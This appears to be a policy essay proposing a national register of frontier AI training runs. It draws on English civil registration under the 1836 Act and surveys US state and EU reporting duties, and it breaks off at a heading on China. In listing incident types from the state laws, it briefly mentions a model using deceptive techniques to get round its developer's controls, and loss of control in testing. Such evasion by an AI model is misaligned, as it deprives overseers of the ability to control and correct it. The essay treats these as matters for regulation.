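# A compulsory national register of frontier AI training runs, modelled on the English civil registration act of 1836

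## Civil registration, training runs and proposals for a register

Civil registration is the state's recording of births, deaths and marriages. England and Wales have had it since 1837, under an 1836 Act. A local official enters each event on a standard form, and a central office in London holds a copy of every entry. A register of frontier AI training runs would similarly record the computations that produce the most capable AI models of the day. Since 2023 a small group of legal and policy scholars has argued that governments should register such models. Under their proposals, registration starts when a company puts a model on the market, so a training run could begin and end without any entry. England's registers had a similar gap before 1837, because they recorded baptisms and omitted the births of children who were not baptised.

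### The parish registers

The church kept England's first general registers. In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, ordered every parish to keep a book in a coffer with two locks. Each Sunday the parson had to record the week's weddings, christenings and burials in front of a churchwarden or face a fine of three shillings and fourpence, according to *Registration*, an article in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1860. The clergy kept these books for three centuries, with one break. In 1653 the republican government gave the work to registrars whom the parishioners chose, and had them record births instead of baptisms. The scheme ended when the monarchy returned in 1660.

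An Act of 1812 gave the parishes printed books with fixed columns and required the clergy to send a copy to the diocese every year. Its title mentioned registers of births, but its forms had no place to record a birth. The burial form recorded the date of the burial, and the baptism form recorded only the date of the ceremony, so the register did not distinguish a child christened at ten days old from one christened at ten years old.

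This caused trouble in court, because title to property often depended on age and descent. The lawyer and MP John Wilks described the results to the House of Commons in 1833, in a speech recorded in Hansard under *Parochial Registration*. Some clergymen wrote a date of birth beside the baptism anyway, but the Court of King's Bench would not accept it as evidence. Wilks told of a bridegroom of about twenty-three whose baptism and marriage were entered under the same date in the same book, because the parson would not marry him unbaptised. Families without a usable entry relied on private papers, and forgers supplied false ones. The Solicitor General told the House of "a regular manufactory of Bibles", artificially aged, with false family entries. The yearly copies of the registers gave little protection either. In dioceses such as London, Bristol and Chester, at least a quarter of the parishes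 sent none, and many hundreds of copies from elsewhere were held up at the Post Office and eventually burned.

Dissenters, the Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England, were worse off. Wilks, a Dissenter and advocate for their cause, counted 8,260 of their chapels and estimated that there were at least 4 million Dissenters. Many rejected infant baptism and so had no reason to appear in a baptismal register. Their chapels kept their own registers, but Jacob (2023), in *The Impact of Legislative Reform on Baptisms, Marriages and Burials 1836–52*, notes a series of cases in the 1820s in which courts refused to admit them as evidence. A 1753 law recognised only weddings held in church before an Anglican clergyman, with exceptions for Quakers and Jews. Hansard records that a Wigan congregation petitioned Parliament in 1834 about the hardship of having no legal way to register births,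 marriages and deaths.

Actuaries, who price life assurance and annuities, had a different complaint: they needed to know what share of people died at each age, but parish burial records missed some deaths and so made lives look longer than they were. Suppose that 15 of every 1,000 men aged forty die in a year, and that five of the 15 are buried in a chapel graveyard or a private cemetery. The parish books would then show a death rate of 1.0% instead of the true 1.5%. A fund that promised pensions to widows on that basis would collect too little and fail. Cullen (1974), in *The Making of the Civil Registration Act of 1836*, cites Dr James Mitchell, who in 1834 blamed the failure of societies for widows and orphans on the poor state of statistics. Doctors also wanted the cause of each death recorded, and Jacob writes that medical journalists pressed for this after the cholera epidemic of 1831–2.

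### The Act of 1836

Wilks got a select committee, which took evidence from clergymen, lawyers, antiquaries, statisticians, doctors and members of the excluded denominations. Bills followed but failed. According to Hansard, the home secretary, Lord John Russell, introduced a bill for general registration and a bill on the marriages of Dissenters in a single speech in February 1836. When Lord Melbourne, the prime minister, took them to the Lords in July, he asked the House, again according to Hansard, to consider them together because both were meant to relieve Dissenters.

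The Registration Act set up a civil record of births, deaths and marriages, regardless of religion. Local registrars would make the entries and a new General Register Office in London would hold the copies, while the clergy kept their own registers of baptisms and burials. The Marriage Act let couples marry in a registered chapel with a registrar present, or before a registrar with no religious rite. It relied on the Registration Act for its officials, which is a practical reason Parliament passed the two together. The Spectator printed an abstract that August, in *The Registration Act*, because it considered the full texts "little better than a mass of verbiage".

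Both Acts were due to take effect on 1 March 1837. The new registration districts followed the unions, groups of parishes that jointly ran poor relief, and about 1,300 parishes had not yet joined one. According to Hansard, Russell gave this as a reason for delay and added that the new officers needed time to learn their duties. Parliament postponed both Acts through *An Act to suspend for a limited Time*, and registration began on 1 July.

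Cullen dates modern vital statistics in England and Wales from the 1836 Act and credits it with removing one of the Dissenters' main grievances. Jacob is less enthusiastic, writing that the Act largely satisfied the Dissenters but disappointed the statisticians because it left gaps in the duty to report births.

### Training runs, weights and compute

A frontier AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that represent a piece of text and, through a long series of additions and multiplications, produces numbers that represent more text. The results of this arithmetic depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that people write the learning procedure, and a computer then finds the weights by trial and error.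 In outline, the procedure feeds in a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. A training run is the whole of this computation, from its start to a finished or abandoned version of the model.

The run produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, and can use the model or train it further without repeating the original training.

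Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a run uses. For the largest models, people write this number as a power of ten, where 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. In an invented case, the example run, a California company (the developer) trains a model with 3.1 × 10^26 operations. It uses 100,000 chips, with 60% in Texas, 30% in Ohio and 10% in Norway. Other firms (the compute providers) may own the chips. If the work divides in proportion to the chips, the Texas site performs 1.86 × 10^26 operations, Ohio 0.93 × 10^26 and Norway 0.31 × 10^26. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes about ninety days.

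Governments care about the largest runs because of the models they produce and how little outsiders can find out about them. Hadfield points out that a general-purpose model can serve almost any use, that nobody can yet predict which abilities will appear as models grow, and that companies develop the models under trade secrecy. Researchers outside the companies cannot rebuild a frontier model to see how it behaves, as a regulator might buy a car and crash it, because the training costs too much. Hadfield also notes that leading scientists disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton fear a threat to humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun thinks such fears are ridiculous. Hadfield treats the dispute as a reason to gather facts before making rules.

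Laws use training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, would have preferred to sort models by tested capabilities, but judged the tests too weak. Compute can be stated as a number and tends to rise with what a model can do, so it can be used to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. A fixed threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many more, because training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold over 13 years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A fixed threshold can also miss capable models, as McKernon and colleagues acknowledge, because better algorithms let later models do more with the same compute.

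### What the published proposals would register

Three proposals describe a register of large models in some detail. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield helped write all three, so they are better read as one idea in development than as three independent endorsements.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that governments register generative models above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues proposed registering any model trained with at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens (word fragments), or with at least 10^12 active parameters (the weights in use at one time). For models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields, such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, 10^23 operations would be enough. The example run's operations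 are three times the general threshold of 10^26. Hadfield's 2026 article returns to the less precise word "frontier" and explains that the line marks where the state's knowledge ends, which is not necessarily where danger begins. All three proposals would register models, and the 2024 scheme would let a family of similar versions share an entry.

For a register of runs, the timing of the report matters most. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in 2023 that governments should know who is training the most advanced models, but they did not specify when during training a developer should report, and their ban covers only the deployment or use of an unregistered model. The 2026 article likewise puts the duty on developers who seek to deploy in the country. The 2024 plan by McKernon and colleagues explicitly requires developers to register before they give the public access. If the example run finished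 in April and the company used the model only internally until releasing it in October, the 2024 plan would not require the company to tell the government about it until October. If the company never released the model, it would not have to register it.

McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier registration date but rejected it for now. They argue that early in development a company cannot report what a model can do or how much compute its later training will take. Developers also make many versions that they never release, and reporting each one would burden both them and the registry. The argument has some force, but their own examples support earlier registration. American law requires registration of a new drug before clinical trials, of a pesticide before manufacture, and of a nuclear facility from the design stage. McKernon and colleagues also concede that a model can do harm before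 release, through loss of control in testing or theft of its weights, and that in the long term governments should be able to see what happens during development.

A register of runs could address the worry about unreliable information by recording the developer, the sites and the planned compute when a run starts, and the actual total when it ends. The burden depends on the threshold for registration. McKernon and colleagues report that only a handful of companies could train frontier models in 2024. For those companies, a notice for each large run is not much paperwork. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already asked developers to report ongoing and planned training of the largest models, though the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) lists pre-approvals and reports of data-centre use as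 possible next steps, alongside controls at release.

The analogy with baptism and birth is imperfect. A christening did not change what a child could do, whereas releasing a model raises the risk by exposing it to many users, some of them hostile. That is a good reason to require an entry at deployment, but it does not remove the need for the earlier entry.

The proposals largely agree that a national government office should keep the register. Hadfield and colleagues suggested a secure office inside the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. McKernon and colleagues proposed a national register that the government runs itself, with little outsourcing, and that is compatible with other countries' registers. In 2026, Hadfield also described a national registry whose expert staff might become the core of a later regulator. The developer would tell the office about the model's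 size, data, tests and known risks, largely in confidence.

The stated purposes have changed little. In 2023 they were to learn who builds these models, help enforce existing law on exports and biological weapons, build expertise in government, and lay a foundation for later rules such as licensing. The 2024 report lists much the same purposes. The 2026 article puts more emphasis on a power already implicit in the ban on unregistered models. If commercial buyers must check that a model is registered, suspending the registration takes the model off the market. Parish and civil registers gave no such power, because they recorded events that removing an entry could not undo.

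McKernon and colleagues (2024) list leaked trade secrets and excessive paperwork among the risks of a register, and admit that developers have an incentive to stay off it. In the 1830s, by contrast, Dissenters petitioned to be included. McKernon and colleagues also deny that registration is a "foot in the door" for heavy regulation, but the denial is less persuasive because the same passage lists licensing, audits and compulsory off-switches among the things that a registry could later support.

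### Earlier comparisons with civil registration

Writers on AI registers usually model them on commercial registers, such as those for companies, vehicles, medical devices and pesticides. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for instance, describes the scholar Werbach's plan to register AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) in tiers modelled on corporate law. Writers mention civil registration less often. Hadfield's 2026 article has one sentence on it, about recording births, marriages and deaths for tax purposes.

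The closest comparison comes from work on whether some future AI systems should count as legal persons. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that civil registration "could be adapted to Future AI Systems", with an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. That certificate would recognise a holder of rights, whereas an entry for a training run would record something a company did, without affecting the model's legal status.

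None of these works draws on the 1836 Act or treats the training run as the event to register. Comparing the two therefore joins separate literatures on the history of English civil registration and on AI law. In the debate on personhood, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) contrasts the company, which registration typically creates, with the human being, whom the state only recognises after birth. A training run is like a birth in this respect, because it takes place whether or not anyone reports it. An unregistered run still produces a working model, so the registrar has to find out about it some other way.

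## How the 1836 system carried a record from a household to London

The 1836 Act required each local registrar to "inform himself carefully of every birth and every death" in a small district and record them in a printed book. Parents had to supply the facts if the registrar asked. Every three months the registrar copied out the new entries. The superintendent registrar, a more senior official, checked the copy against the book and posted it to the General Register Office in London, where staff checked it again, bound it and indexed it. The rules come from the Act, as printed in Pratt's *A Collection of the Public General Statutes Passed in the Last Session* (1836). Most of the figures come from the Registrar-General's first annual report (1839), in which the head of the new office described his own results.

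### Officers borrowed from the Poor Law

The Crown appointed the Registrar General, T. H. Lister, and could dismiss him at any time. Outside London, Parliament relied on the elected boards of guardians that already ran poor relief in unions of parishes under a law of 1834. The 1836 Act required each board to divide its union into districts, appoint a registrar for each one, and provide an office where the registers would be safe. The board's clerk became superintendent registrar unless he refused or did not qualify, in which case the guardians chose someone else. Lister approved the districts and offices and set the qualifications. He could also dismiss registrars and superintendents at any time, even though the guardians had appointed them.

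Most clerks took the extra job. According to the Registrar-General's report, 500 of the 618 superintendent registrars at the end of 1838 were guardians' clerks. The guardians had picked another 62 after their clerks declined, and Lister had appointed the remaining 56 in places that had no guardians. Of the 2,193 registrars of births and deaths, 1,021 already worked for a Poor Law union, including 500 relieving officers, who dealt with people applying for relief, and 416 medical officers. The other registrars included 437 people in trade and another 111 medical men.

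Lister intended the registrar's work to be part-time. In a circular to the guardians he recommended districts of about 5,000 people, which would each produce fewer than 300 entries a year. He conceded that this would not fill a registrar's time, but he cared more that no birth or death should escape notice. He set few requirements for candidates. A registrar had to be a householder in the district and could not hold a second one. Lister also excluded bankrupts and anyone who had recently sought relief from debts, because registrars would sometimes handle public money.

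Parliament thus got a national network without recruiting one from scratch. But the network depended on boards that had other work, and at first the Act gave Lister no remedy if a board neglected its part. *An Act to explain and amend Two Acts*, which became law on 30 June 1837, added several remedies. If a board had not drawn its districts, the Poor Law Commissioners, who supervised the unions nationally, would draw them. If it left a post empty for fourteen days, Lister could fill it. If it would not provide an office, the Treasury could spend up to £300 on one and charge the guardians for it.

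### What the postponement bought

The other weakness was that many parishes had no guardians, which was the main reason the start of registration was delayed from March to July 1837. Russell had expected about 1,300 of these parishes to join unions by July. The Registrar-General's report shows that 862 did, under 33 new boards, and that 1,329 parishes, townships and other places were still outside the unions when registration began.

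For most of those places, the Poor Law Commissioners created temporary districts and appointed a registrar to each. Lister grouped these districts under 71 temporary superintendents. Without the four-month delay, about 2,200 places would have needed temporary arrangements, so the delay reduced the number by roughly two-fifths.

The delay also left time to fix a gap in the law. Some small pieces of land belonged to no parish and were too isolated to become separate districts. Under the original Act no registrar could lawfully record a birth there, even if his district surrounded the place. The amending Act of 30 June let Lister attach such places to neighbouring districts, and he issued the first order on 3 July.

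In May the heads of the physicians', surgeons' and apothecaries' societies pledged to give an authentic name for the fatal disease whenever a patient died, and urged other practitioners to do the same. Dissenting congregations had registered only 90 chapels for weddings by 1 July, but registered 529 more in the next three months. Parliament's suspending Act also moved the first delivery of copies from July to October, giving the new registrars a full quarter of entries to work on.

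According to Hansard, an MP named Potter warned the Commons that the postponement would inconvenience couples who were waiting to marry under the new law. Sir Robert Inglis, who disliked both Acts, wanted a longer delay. The church's records continued in the meantime because the older registration laws stayed in force until 30 June, as the Lord Chancellor explained to the Lords (Hansard).

### From the household to the superintendent registrar

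Suppose a girl is born on 10 August 1837 in a district of the size Lister recommended. The registrar has to live in the district and display the title of registrar on or near the front door, so the girl's father knows where to go. He calls on 1 September and gives the facts. The registrar writes them under the printed headings, and the father signs the entry as informant. Without an informant's signature, the entry could not serve as evidence in court.

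The girl's birth becomes entry No. 20 in the registrar's book of births. The printer has already numbered every page and every space for an entry, and the registrar must fill the spaces in order. A missing leaf would leave a gap in the numbers, and nobody could later insert an extra birth between Nos. 20 and 21. The registrar corrects any mistake in the margin, in front of the parents or other witnesses, and leaves the original words as they are. When not in use, the book stays in a locked iron box with two keys, one kept by the registrar and the other by the superintendent.

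When the quarter ends on 30 September, the registrar copies all the births since July onto forms supplied by London and signs the copy as true. Each copied entry keeps its number from the book. Lister wanted exact transcripts. For marriages, which followed the same procedure, he told registrars to repeat even a misspelt name. The paper for the marriage copies had a special watermark to make it harder to substitute a false page. A registrar with no births to report still had to send a signed certificate saying so, so that nobody would mistake a lost copy for a quarter without births.

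The Act required registrars to deliver these copies in the month after each quarter, but Lister's circular of August 1837 gave them until the middle of November for the first one. The superintendent registrar then compared the copy with the original book page by page and signed each correct page. If the numbers skipped, the superintendent had to find the missing part. A registrar who had left out an entry or put one in the wrong place had to write out that leaf again.

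The superintendent had to post the copies by 20 November, with births, deaths and marriages in separate covers. In a separate letter sent the same day, he stated whether the set was complete and, if not, what was missing. Many of the old parish copies had never got past the Post Office. The new packets travelled free of postage, and the letter meant officials in London could notice if one went missing. Anyone who had still not delivered a copy a month after a formal request could be fined up to £10.

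More than 14,000 people prepared copies in the first year. Most were Anglican clergymen, 11,694 of them, to whom Lister had sent marriage registers. The rest included the registrars of births and deaths, 817 registrars of marriages (about half of whom also registered births and deaths), 90 Quaker officers and 36 secretaries of synagogues. They produced over 80,000 papers with 847,149 entries: 399,712 births, 335,956 deaths and 111,481 marriages.

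Superintendents compared 739,737 of these entries with the originals, according to the Registrar-General's report. The other 107,412 were the marriages that clergymen, Quakers and Jews had registered themselves. Those copies went to London through the superintendent's office, but only the person who wrote them vouched for their accuracy.

### Examination, binding and indexing in London

At the General Register Office, Lister's staff examined every leaf and entry of the copies for erasures, insertions, omissions and other defects. When something needed explaining, the office wrote to the person who had made the entry and kept the reply on file in case a question arose later. Doubts about an entry could therefore be raised long before a family needed it in court. The office also pointed out harmless slips so that registrars would avoid them in future.

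The office sent 10,831 letters to registrars and 3,221 to clergymen about the first year's copies. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the letters to clergymen dealt only with defects that required an explanation, while those to registrars also dealt with sending the copies. Neither total is a count of errors, since one letter might raise several points.

The clergy's copies still drew more letters, about 30 for every 1,000 entries against about 15 for the registrars' copies, even though the registrars' total covers more subjects. One likely reason is that a superintendent had already compared the registrars' copies with the books. It may also matter that a marriage entry describes two people and their fathers, which leaves more room for mistakes, and that the average clergyman made only about nine entries a year.

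The marriage returns also show how little the central office could do without authority over the people who made the entries. Clergymen were supposed to record whether a wedding had followed banns (a public announcement in church), a licence or a registrar's certificate. They left this out of 24% of Anglican marriages in the first quarter and, after months of letters from London, still left it out of 22% in the fourth. Lister acknowledged in a circular that he had no official power to direct the clergy on how to register. He could only explain the requirement and publish how often they left the detail out, in the hope of embarrassing them.

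Central checking was also limited because the staff in London saw only the copies. They could spot a missing signature or an altered date, but they could not tell whether a father had given a false name or whether the registrar had missed a birth. Similarly, an office that read reports of training runs could see that a developer had left out the training compute, but it could not tell from the form alone whether a figure was true.

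After the examination, the staff sorted the leaves by place, numbered the pages and bound them into volumes, which they kept in fireproof cases. Entries from one district stayed close together, and those from one county usually went into the same volume. Each quarter had separate volumes for births, deaths and marriages.

The order of the volumes helped only people who knew where an event had taken place, so the staff also made an alphabetical index. They transcribed the details of each entry on to paper, separated the transcripts, and sorted them by surname and, where a surname was common, by first name. They then copied the sorted list into an index book. Each line gave the name, the superintendent registrar's district, the volume and the page. The girl born in August would appear under her parent's surname in the births index for the September quarter. If her father had waited until October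 to register her, she would have been in the December index, because the volumes followed the date of registration.

The first year needed twelve indexes, one for each kind of event in each quarter, with 958,630 lines in all. There were more lines than entries because each marriage appeared twice, under the husband's surname and under the wife's surname before marriage. Lister wrote that checks at both stages made it "almost impossible" for an error to pass undetected, though he published no count of the errors his staff found or missed.

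Before 1837, a person who did not know the right parish might have had to search more than 10,000 registers, and Lister knew of one search abandoned as hopeless. He expected that anyone with a surname and an approximate date could now do the same search in a few minutes. A particular search in London cost one shilling and a certified copy cost 2s 6d. A court had to accept a copy bearing the office's seal as evidence of the birth without further proof, so the family did not need to produce the original book, which stayed with the registrar until it was full and then went to the superintendent's office.

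### Fees and who paid them

Local registrars had no salary for this work. The Act paid them 2s 6d for each of the first twenty entries "in every year", in the wording of Pratt's text, and one shilling for each one after that, with births and deaths counted together. (A pound was 20 shillings, and a shilling was 12 pence.) The registrar drew up an account every quarter. The summary that The Spectator printed in August 1836 gives the impression that the higher rate also began again each quarter, because it describes the quarterly account and then gives the rates without saying that the twenty entries were counted over a year.

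A registrar who made 300 entries in a year, 75 in each quarter, would earn £16 10s. In the first quarter, the first 20 entries would bring in £2 10s at 2s 6d each, and the other 55 would bring in £2 15s at 1s each, for a total of £5 5s. In each later quarter, all 75 entries would be paid at 1s each, for a total of £3 15s. If the higher rate had applied to the first 20 entries of every quarter, the registrar would have earned £21 a year.

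The scale paid registrars more per entry in small districts. A registrar with 60 entries a year averaged 1s 6d an entry, while one with 300 averaged a little over 1s 1d. Payment by the entry also gave registrars a reason to look for events to register. The paperwork limited abuse, because the superintendent had to verify the registrar's account before the guardians paid, and Lister told superintendents to allow no fee for an entry that the informant had not signed.

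The guardians or parish overseers paid the registrar out of the poor rates, the local tax that funded poor relief. In a union, they charged each fee to the parish where the birth or death had occurred. The poor rates also paid for the register offices, books and forms. The national government paid for the General Register Office, including Lister's salary of up to £1,000 a year, and gave superintendents twopence for every entry in the copies they sent to London. Clergymen originally received nothing for their copies, but Parliament granted them sixpence an entry in the amending Act, also from the poor rates.

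Applying these rates to the first year's entries gives a rough cost, assuming every registrar made at least twenty entries.

| Payment | Rate | Who bore the cost | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrars, for births and deaths | 2s 6d for the first twenty in the year, then 1s | Local ratepayers | £40,100 |
| Superintendent registrars, for entries in the copies | 2d | National government | £7,100 |
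| Anglican clergy, for copies of marriages | 6d | Local ratepayers | £2,700 |

On this estimate, local ratepayers bore about 86% of the per-entry payments. The sums exclude London salaries and the cost of buildings, books and forms. Even £40,100, spread over some 2,200 districts, came to only about £18 for each registrar, which was workable because most had another occupation. Fees like these could not support a local registrar of training runs, who might make only a few entries a year. Such an office would need a fixed budget, or staff who already had other work.

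## What AI developers must already report to governments

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States, the European Union or China requires developers to report every frontier training run. California, New York and Illinois collect reports about companies, incidents and risks. China registers algorithms and the services that use them. The EU comes closest, because developers must notify it of each very large model they intend to sell there, and the notice can be due during training. The only reporting requirement aimed at training runs themselves was a US one that ended in January 2025.

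### Who the three state laws cover

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

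Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out two thresholds that the three laws share. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must report serious incidents and publish a short report when they release a model. Most of the other duties apply only to large developers.

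Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the opening section of the RAISE Act, a model's training compute includes the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A company that used 0.9 × 10^26 operations on the original run and 0.2 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning would therefore have a frontier model, because the total exceeds the threshold of 10^26.

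New York's definition of a developer also covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough compute. In the example run, the California company would become a frontier developer on the first day, about ninety days before it had a finished model. But the definition of a frontier model depends on compute already used, and at 4 × 10^19 operations a second, the run would not pass 10^26 operations until about its twenty-ninth day. If something went badly wrong in the second week, the company could argue that the partly trained model was not yet a frontier model, so it had nothing to report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same gap. It also covers a person who "initiates the training", but it lacks New York's wording on intended compute.

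These definitions determine which companies the laws cover. Neither New York nor Illinois requires a notice when a training run starts, crosses the threshold or ends.

### A register of companies

New York and Illinois have registers of companies, not of training runs. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file. They file it with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and insurers. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets almost the same rule from 1 January 2027, but developers there file with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency.

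The statement gives the company's names, its main address, its offices in the state and three people officials can contact. A private company must also list everyone who holds 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need list only holders of 50% or more, and many such companies have no holder that large.

New York requires a new statement every two years and Illinois every year. Both require one sooner if the reported facts change materially or if a frontier model changes owners. The statement does not have to name any models, so an official could learn that a model had changed owners without learning which one.

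New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the portal and that large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. These developers include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Each company files one statement however many frontier models it trains, and training another model does not by itself require a new statement. The register therefore lists developers, whereas one based on birth registration would record each new model.

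The portal still provides some of what a register of training runs would need. New York and Illinois will both publish the names of companies that have filed, so an outsider could notice if a well-known developer was missing. Both states also divide administrative costs among the large developers, so the office's income does not depend on the number of entries, unlike a registrar's in 1837.

New York's office might be able to require developers to list training runs in the statement without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Its examples are follow-up information after an incident, plans and protocols, and copies of safety frameworks. They do not include training runs, but the list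 is not exhaustive. A developer could object, with some force, that the legislature asked for facts about a company's identity and ownership, and that a schedule of training plans is a different kind of request. Even so, a rule requiring each run's start date and planned compute would be easier to obtain than a new statute.

Such a rule would cover only part of the country's training. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The example run uses chips in Texas, Ohio and Norway. If none of the development work took place in New York, the company would not have to file there until it offered or operated the model in the state.

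California keeps no comparable list, and SB 53 does not require an ownership statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison implies otherwise by including the statement among the "core requirements" that Illinois shares with the other two states.

### Reports of incidents and internal risks

All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois define four kinds:

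- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or more than $1 billion of damage, through causes such as weapons or cyberattacks;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

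The first of these is so narrow that if a thief copied the weights from the example run and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident in either state. A register of runs would not reveal the theft either, but it would at least show officials that the weights existed.

In New York, a developer must report an incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to believe so (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, and the report goes to both the emergency agency and the attorney general. California allows 15 days, according to the bill-summary service BillTrack50, and reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (California Governor's Office, 2025). In New York and Illinois, an imminent danger to life shortens the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must then tell the police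 or another suitable authority.

An incident report in New York gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports. The statute does not require the report to name the model or identify the training run that produced it. If two incidents involved versions of the same model, officials would have to work that out from the descriptions or ask the developer.

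Large developers in New York and Illinois must submit a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless a developer arranges a different schedule. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires similar summaries, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

This duty is the most useful one for a model that is never released. If the developer of the example run assessed the risks while it used the model internally from April to October, a state could first learn of the model from the quarterly summary. But the law does not expressly require the summary to identify the model, its training compute or the sites. The summaries are due quarterly, like the registrars' copies from 1837, but a developer with no assessment to summarise has nothing to send, whereas a registrar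 with no births to report had to send a certificate saying so.

The choice to collect risk assessments was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. The law aims to give later policymakers better evidence about risk. The paper adds that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials checking a company's claims would benefit from a list of the models those claims ought to cover, but the state laws do not give them one.

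### Reports at release

The fullest reports on individual models go to the public. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. California's requirement is identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and Illinois has closely matching terms.

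The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the system card or model card that companies already publish with a new model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. That format would make it easier for an office to load them into a database.

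The report does not have to include most of what an entry for a training run would record: when training began and ended, how much compute it used, where the chips were, and who owned them. The only date required is the release date. The report is also not due until the model's public launch. Giving a model to outside testers does not count as deployment, so the developer of the example run could send its model to an evaluator in June and not have to publish a report until October.

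Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring an independent audit every year, starting in January 2028 or ninety days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries. The auditor may see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, and could well learn of a training run that the public doesn't know about. But the audit doesn't cover the disclosure statement, which is in a different part of the Act, and the auditor doesn't have to list the company's training runs.

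### The European Union's notice of a large model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 ties reporting to individual models and sets its threshold at one-tenth of the American states' level. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes clear that it will. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025.

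The words about what will happen mean that notice can fall due during the training run. The Act's preamble says that developers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore say that providers should estimate the total before the main training run begins. The example run would pass 10^25 operations on its third day. A developer that had not foreseen this would have until about the seventeenth day to notify the Commission, but one that had foreseen it and meant to sell the model in Europe would have to do so earlier.

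The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means its training compute. With the notice, the provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model it learns about in another way as having systemic risk, and it must publish a list of such models. It can request technical documentation, which includes the compute used, the training time and other details of the training. A notice and a follow-up request could supply much of a run's entry in the register.

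One important limit of the system for this purpose is that its duties are tied to the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and a company that never offers its model in the EU may not count as a provider. A developer might run the example computation for its own research, notify nobody, and later decide to sell the model in Europe. The Commission could then require a notice, but the run would be over. The early notice therefore works best for companies that already intend to sell in the EU, which at present include most of the large American developers.

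Each notice is also limited to one model, however many computations went into it. The Act does not require a separate notice when a run ends or the developer abandons it, and the provider need not state where the chips are. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. Those reports, like the American ones, describe what went wrong with a model and do not record its training.

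### China's filings

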